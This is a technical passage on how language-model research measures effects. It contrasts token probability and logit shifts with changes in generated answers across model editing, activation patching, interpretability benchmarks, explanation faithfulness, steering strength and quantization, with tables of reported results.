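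Errors in scoring the generated text add to the disagreement. Two of the researchers checked 2,400 continuations by hand. Models often repeated a person's name instead of using a pronoun, which the program counts as correct. The program also missed wrong pronouns that came after a right one, and it sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else. The 20.2% therefore includes both real differences between probabilities and generated text and mistakes in scoring that text.

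### Scoring an edited fact by comparing two answers

The choice of test matters especially in research that edits facts in a model. One common score counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Suppose a researcher edits a model to name Toronto as the capital of Canada, and the probabilities afterwards are 0.30 for Vancouver, 0.20 for Toronto and 0.10 for Ottawa. The edit passes because Toronto is more probable than Ottawa, but greedy decoding produces Vancouver.

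Researchers use the same kind of comparison to check that an edit has left other facts unchanged. In an example from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, an edit changes one person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test question is where a colleague works. The model passes if it gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts, even if it would now name a third institution.

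*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of outdated facts, measured how far comparisons of answer probabilities can depart from what a model writes. It selected questions on which a model gave an outdated answer a higher probability than the current one, then added a date to the start of the prompt.

| Model | Current answer more probable, with date | Current answer written, without date | Current answer written, with date |
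|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 61% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 21% | 15% |
| Mistral | 79% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama | 81% | 5% | 1% |

The study selected only questions on which the comparison favored the outdated answer when the date was absent, so without the date the first column would be 0% in every row. The date therefore looks highly effective when the test compares two answers. However, Qwen-7B and Llama wrote the current answer less often with the date than without it. Even without the date, Qwen-7B wrote the current answer to 21% of these questions.

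### What teacher forcing conceals

Another common score uses teacher forcing and counts how many tokens of the reference answer are the most probable at their positions. A model can predict many of these tokens without any knowledge of the fact. After the test supplies "Massachusetts", for example, the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* measured this effect in an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered 2,000 questions in its own words, and a second model judged that 33% of the answers matched the reference. On those questions, 40.6% of the reference tokens were the most probable at their positions, compared with 37.6% on the remaining questions. The token score therefore barely distinguished the questions the model could answer from those it could not.

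Requiring every token to match does not solve the problem. Only 0.5% of the answers the judge had accepted passed this test, because a model can express the same fact in many ways. The paper proposes comparing the model's next-token distribution at the end of the question before and after an edit, for instance by KL divergence. This comparison needs no reference answer, but it also counts a change from "The" to "It" as a change in behavior.

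*The Mirage of Model Editing* measured how much such scoring choices had inflated the results of editing methods. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%. When Llama-2-7B freely wrote answers to questions it had got wrong before the edit, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%. The new questions don't explain most of the drop, because the same edits, averaged over three models, scored 95.6% under the older procedure and 38.9% under the new one.

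The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each column of the table includes the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Method | Teacher forcing, question only | Instructions added | Model continues its own text | A second model judges the answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
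| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the first four methods' scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. The last change, no longer cutting each answer off at the length of the reference, lowered them more, by 17 to 37 points. The cutoff had hidden anything the model wrote afterwards. Without instructions in the prompt, removing the cutoff alone reduced FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

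Some of the text after that point contradicted the answer or added errors. One model correctly named April 1st and then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In other cases the model gave the right name but kept repeating it. An edit with that result has changed the fact but also damaged the model's ability to finish a reply. A single success rate does not distinguish this from an edit that never changed the fact.

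*The Mirage of Model Editing* criticizes the scoring used in a body of work that includes the neuron-level edits Yao and colleagues tested in 2023. The 99% they reported for ROME was therefore measured under teacher forcing and is not a rate of correct written answers.

### Scoring edits in 2026

Some newer work reports both kinds of score. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied thousands of edits to a model one after another and tested all of them at the end. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and questions that combine them. GLIME is their method.

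| Method | Teacher forcing | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| WISE | 47.9% | 19.3% |
| GRACE | 31.0% | 3.5% |
| R-ROME | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| FT-L | 2.1% | 3.5% |

GLIME and AlphaEdit are only 2.5 points apart under teacher forcing but almost 23 points apart in written answers, so the older score alone would have missed most of the difference between them. The last two methods score slightly higher in written answers than under teacher forcing, possibly because a written answer can include a few other words before the new answer, whereas teacher forcing requires the new answer to start immediately.

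Writing the new fact is also easier than using it. On questions that require combining an edited fact with other facts, Jung and colleagues report 18.4% accuracy for GLIME and 7.9% for AlphaEdit.

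## What a shift shows when the answer stays the same

A shift in token probability that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't matter to someone who reads only the final text. But researchers often depend on such shifts to find which parts of a model produce an answer, because many components contribute to most answers and few can change the answer alone. Continuous measures detect these partial contributions, but they also detect shifts that have little to do with the answer.

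### Copying an internal state from one run to another

Activation patching is a standard way to trace the partial contributions of a model's components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal values. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is Rome. In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the Eiffel run. If Paris becomes more likely relative to Rome, that component probably carries information about the landmark.

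Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying a component's values from one prompt to another over setting them to zero, because the two prompts differ in only one respect. If a component detects only that the sentence is about a place, copying its values changes little.

The usual score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied value restores. With D for the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome,

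score = (D patched − D Colosseum) / (D Eiffel − D Colosseum)

A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Paris overtakes Rome only when the patched D rises above zero. If D is +3 in the Eiffel run and −3 in the Colosseum run, this requires a score above 0.5. If the values are +1 and −5, it requires a score above 0.83. Patching a component that scores 0.4 therefore leaves Rome ahead in both cases, although the component accounts for a large part of the difference between the runs.

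The direction of copying also matters. Copying Eiffel values into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer "Paris". Copying Colosseum values into the Eiffel run tests whether the model needs that component to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components. If the answer requires both, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but damaging either one breaks it. If either is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one has no effect. A component can therefore matter even when copying in one direction produces no shift.

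Backup components can also hide a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts of the network made up for about 70% of what a removed component had added to the logits. A continuous measure still shows the remaining 30%, but that may be too small to change the answer.

### How the choice of measure affects the findings

Even the choice between continuous measures can change which part of a model looks important. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. At each token of the subject's name, they patched five feed-forward layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the name's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

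| Altered prompt | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject's name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Same name with random noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Earlier work proposed that models recall facts mainly at the last token of the subject. The results clearly support this when effects are measured by probability. But when they are measured by logit difference, the last token's effect is only slightly larger than that of the middle tokens, and with random noise it is smaller.

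Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more because each component adds a vector to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. So a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but not to a probability. The logit difference therefore measures the component's contribution as the same whatever the starting probability.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They tested attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention step, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. A harmful head therefore had to lower the probability of the right name by at least 0.027. That name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the run they patched,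 so no head could lower it by more than that on average. One of two heads that earlier work had identified as harmful lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch merely damages the model, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose the Colosseum run gives Rome a probability of 0.90 and Paris 0.01, and the Eiffel run gives the reverse. A patch that scrambles the model leaves Rome at 0.02 and Paris at 0.01. Paris's logit minus Rome's rises from −4.5 to −0.7, for a score of 0.42, although Paris is no more probable than before. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's own logit or log-probability to catch this.

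They accept discrete measures such as accuracy for testing a proposed circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task. The test replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model still answers correctly. They expect a result close to a yes or no, and all reasonable measures should agree. Partial credit is mainly a problem when researchers test components one at a time.

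### A shift of almost half the margin

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report a continuous and a discrete measure for the same patches. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the right name led the wrong one by about 3.5 logits on average. Each patch copied values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name. Their continuous measure is the share of the lead that the patch removes, so 100% means the two names are tied.

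| What they patched | Share of the lead removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction within that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole running total after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the running total, found by training | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the running total, computed from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

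A direction is a fixed combination of a layer's values, and the researchers can patch it without changing the rest.

Makelov and colleagues use the second row to argue for the continuous measure. They argue that a component that consistently removes about half the lead is significant even if it flips almost no predictions, because three such components together would change the prediction. If the effects are additive, two would remove 93% of the lead and three would remove 140%.

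In the last row, the average is above 100%, which the researchers describe as a sign that the patch reverses the model's preference more often than not. Yet this patch flipped only 45.1% of predictions. A few large values can raise the average. If a patch removes 200% of the lead in one sentence and 90% in two others, the average is 127%, but only one of the three answers changes.

The model does not normally use the direction in the second row. Swapping the whole layer slightly increased the correct name's lead, so the layer did not normally carry the information about name order. The trained direction combined two parts. The first differed between the sentences but affected nothing later in the network. The second could affect the output but barely differed between the sentences. Patching the first part alone removed 0% of the lead, patching the second alone removed 13.5%, and patching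 both together removed 46.7%.

A three-unit network from the same paper shows how this can happen. For an input x, its units have the values x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). If a researcher patches the combined direction of the first two units with its value from a run with an input of 5, the units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, just as it would be for an input of 5, although neither patched unit normally affects the output.

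Counting flips would not reveal this error, because the patch in the small network changes the output completely. A better check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. For the direction in the fourth row of the table, this reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which suggests that the model uses that direction.

### What current benchmarks measure

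Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of measure in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study model internals. To score a circuit, they replace everything outside it with values from an altered prompt and calculate how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit preserves. They repeat this at ten circuit sizes and average the distance from full recovery, so 0 is the best score.

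They also score random circuits, which average between 0.68 and 0.75 depending on the task and model. The best method overall scores between 0.00 and 0.22. On easy science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a method that selects whole components instead of connections scores 0.69, barely better than the random circuits' 0.74. On the name-completion task with the same model, another method scores 0.83, worse than random. Readers need the random baseline to see that these two methods found almost nothing.

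The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result, and most of its tasks are scored by counting how often the model gives the expected output. In one task, the model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one. The researchers replace the supposed "carry" value with the one from 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If they have found the right place, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With Llama-3.1-8B, one leading method produced the expected answer in 65% of cases at its best layer. Counting outputs suits this test because the hypothesis predicts a specific answer, and a rise in the probability of 32 would not confirm it if the model still answered 42.

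*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that scored the same kind of test by the share of examples whose output changed as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that several recent studies have proposed continuous scores for circuits. These choices largely follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice, using continuous scores to find contributors and counts to test a specific prediction.

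### Testing a model's explanations

Researchers want to know whether a model's explanation of its answer mentions what influenced that answer. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test that inserts a random word into a question. If the model's answer changes, the word mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The test does not cover words that leave the answer unchanged.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes two objections to the older test. The first is that the test counts a word that moves an answer from 49% to 51% but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. In one example, adding "callous" to a question about where a person might play a guitar at a birthday party lowered the probability of "house" from 94.0% to 76.6%, but the answer did not change, so the test would ignore the word's influence. The second objection is that a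 model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, because the explanation then mentions every word, whether or not it affected the answer.

Their alternative uses the total variation between the answer probabilities before and after the insertion as the size of the shift. It then calculates the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word:

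correlation = (mean shift if mentioned − mean shift if not) / standard deviation of the shift × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

Repeating the whole question no longer helps, because a model scores above zero only if it mentions influential words more often than others. These are the results for Llama-2-70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words that the explanation left out | Correlation |
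|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The older test ranks the ECQA explanations most faithful, but the correlation ranks them last. These explanations tend to repeat much of the question, so they mention influential and unimportant words almost equally often.

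This reversal does not show which of the two changes to the test made the difference. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, separated them in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They tested 75 models with a version of the correlation that records only whether the answer changed. This version explained 92% of the variation in the probability-based score, while the original test explained 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalizing explanations that mention everything rather than from using probabilities.

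That result may depend on the kind of intervention. Most of the inserted words hardly moved the probabilities, so there were few medium-sized shifts that a count of changed answers would miss. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Interventions that often produce shifts like the one caused by "callous" could make the two versions differ more.

Rare flips also lower the correlation. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change an answer and 20% of those that do not. If half of all words change the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If only one word changes the answer for every 100 that do not, the correlation falls to 0.15, although the explanations are just as informative. The 2025 study therefore recommends a measure based on the two percentages, which do not depend on how common flips are.

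Two later studies also judge explanations by answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether reading an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores explanations written as edited inputs by how often the edit changes the model's prediction. The share of edits that did so rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Ignoring smaller shifts is reasonable in this study, because the explanation implies that the edit will change the answer, and an edit that only moves the probability fails to do that.

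### How strong an intervention must be

A shift that is too small to change an answer can still indicate how large an intervention would have to be. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its internal values. If the vector goes into the last step before the logits and nothing rescales the result, each logit changes in a straight line as the strength grows. A rival then overtakes the leader at

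strength = margin / change in the logit difference per unit of strength

Ottawa's logit is 1.39 higher than Toronto's. If each unit of strength moves the difference by 0.2 in Toronto's favor, the two logits become equal at a strength of about 6.9. A researcher could estimate that strength from a test at a strength of 1, even though the test doesn't change the answer.

The calculation has to include every possible rival. If "the" again starts at 0.10, 1.79 behind Ottawa, but gains 0.4 per unit, it catches Ottawa at a strength of 4.5, well before Toronto does. If Ottawa's logit and those of all remaining tokens stay fixed, the probabilities develop as follows:

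| Strength | Ottawa | Toronto | "the" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.316 | 0.215 | 0.390 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.151 | 0.746 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.000 |

Toronto's logit rises throughout, but its probability peaks at a strength of about 5 and then falls. At a strength of 10, the probability is almost back where it started, so a researcher who measured only Toronto's probability at that strength would find almost no change. A token's probability rises only while its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth of all tokens' logits. That average rises as the tokens with the fastest-growing logits gain probability, so the growth of each slower token's logit eventually falls below it.

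In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the probabilities of most tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified model where logits change linearly with steering strength. Only the tokens that steering favors most keep rising in probability, and those it favors least keep falling. The paper also reports the same pattern in real language models steered towards concepts such as "evil" and "joy".

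But in real models, the straight lines hold only approximately and for limited strengths, because later layers respond to the added vector and the model rescales the result before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at very high strengths the logits settle at values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. The logit difference then stops growing, so a rival token that has not caught up by that point may never do so. A slope measured at low strength can be a useful first estimate, but the researcher has to confirm it near the predicted flip.

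Strong steering also damages the model's other predictions. The researchers show that, at low strengths, the model's average loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the strength. Doubling a low strength doubles the shift in the logit difference but roughly quadruples the increase in loss. Steering may therefore produce a given answer only at a strength that ruins the rest of the output.

Their work also gives a reason to look at probabilities when sampled text seems unchanged. They measured how often a concept appeared in the output by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and having a second model judge them. Words related to the concept can become many times more probable and still be too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

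### Score changes as an early warning

If shifts build up before an answer changes, they might warn of a coming failure. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in compressed models that answer questions about images. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a set of 9,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a truck. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed only 265 answers (2.9%) and lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

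They then measured whether compression makes the model behave as if it could not see the image. For comparison, they replaced the model's internal representation of the image with a fixed average. Because there are only two answers, their score reduces to a simple ratio:

score = change in the yes–no logit difference from compression / change from replacing the image

On average, 8-bit compression moved the logit difference 0.94% of the way towards its value without the image, and 4-bit compression moved it 7.6% of the way. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed the same pattern with smaller shifts of 0.02% and 1.4%.

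The score needed to change the answer depends on the margin. If the difference is +2 with the image and −2 without it, the answer changes when the score exceeds 0.5. If the difference is +0.2 with the image and −2 without it, a score above 0.09 is enough. An average of 0.076 is therefore consistent with very few changed answers.

The results do not show that the score works as a warning. If compression changed answers by pushing them towards the no-image answer, the changed answers should match it more often than in a shuffled control. They matched it in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.7% in the control. Because there were only two possible answers, the other 57.4% must have matched the no-image answer before compression and moved away from it.

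The score also depends on what replaces the image. With the average representation, the model answered "yes" to 0.6% of questions, and with all zeros it answered "yes" to every one. Four-bit compression appeared to move the model towards both sets of answers. With a plain gray picture, the score was between −0.042 and 0.004, so the apparent movement disappeared or reversed. Saha and colleagues therefore describe the score as movement towards one chosen replacement, not as evidence that the model is reverting to a general default.

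They also tried to use the shifts to decide which parts of the model should get more bits for each question. With 10% more storage, choosing the best parts after seeing the results reduced their measure of damage by 1.35. Two shuffled versions of the data gave reductions of 1.66 and 1.23. Because one of these was larger than the reduction from the real data, the apparent differences between questions could be noise.

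A lower score did not mean better answers either. One decoding method lowered the average score to −0.688, but accuracy fell by 2.73 percentage points. Saha and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the shifts give early warning. Such a test would measure the shifts under mild compression and check whether they predict which answers change under stronger compression, beyond what the starting margins already predict.

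### What to report with a shift

When a token's probability shifts but the answer stays the same, the shift may not be specific to the fact being tested, it may be no larger than an arbitrary disturbance would cause, or it may never affect what the model writes. Reporting a few more numbers can address these doubts. The table gives an invented example in which a researcher suppresses some neurons linked to Canada's capital and, as a control, the same number of random neurons.

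| | Unmodified model | Chosen neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Ottawa | 0.600 | 0.426 | 0.590 |
| Probability of the strongest rival, Toronto | 0.150 | 0.215 | 0.154 |
| Margin | 1.39 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Greedy token | Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa |

The rival's probability lets a reader see that suppressing the chosen neurons removes about half the margin between the two cities, while suppressing the random ones removes about 3%. If the effects are additive, a second suppression of the same strength would bring the two cities roughly level.

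The rival should be the strongest other token in each run. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. It plots the scores of the four option letters alongside the highest score of any other token, which shows when a letter becomes the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary. The paper reports both logits and probabilities. Logits reveal components that lower an answer's score even when its probability is already close to zero. Probabilities help separate a change in one answer from a change that affects all tokens.

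A good control matches the real intervention in everything except the property under study. If the intervention suppresses certain neurons, the control suppresses the same number of other neurons in the same layers with similar activations. Random neurons alone may not be enough, as the earlier experiment on capital cities showed. Copying values from a related prompt is a stricter test.

How the prompt is disturbed can also create an effect. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the subject's name, the peak effect in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high as when they substituted another name. In the name-completion task, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%, while with a substituted name they kept their normal pattern but attended to the other name. The noise seems to have disrupted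 the mechanism under study, so part of its larger effect may not reflect how the model normally recalls facts.

For a whole test set, researchers should also report the distribution of starting margins and the flip rate, with separate counts of answers that became right and answers that became wrong. They should also report the flip rate between two runs of the unmodified model.

None of these numbers measures what happens in a longer answer, so a claim about what users will see needs generated text, reported with the temperature, truncation rule, number of samples and method of judging the answers. Showing that a component contributes to an answer does not require the answer to change, but it does require a probability shift that is specific to that answer and clearly larger than the shift in the control.
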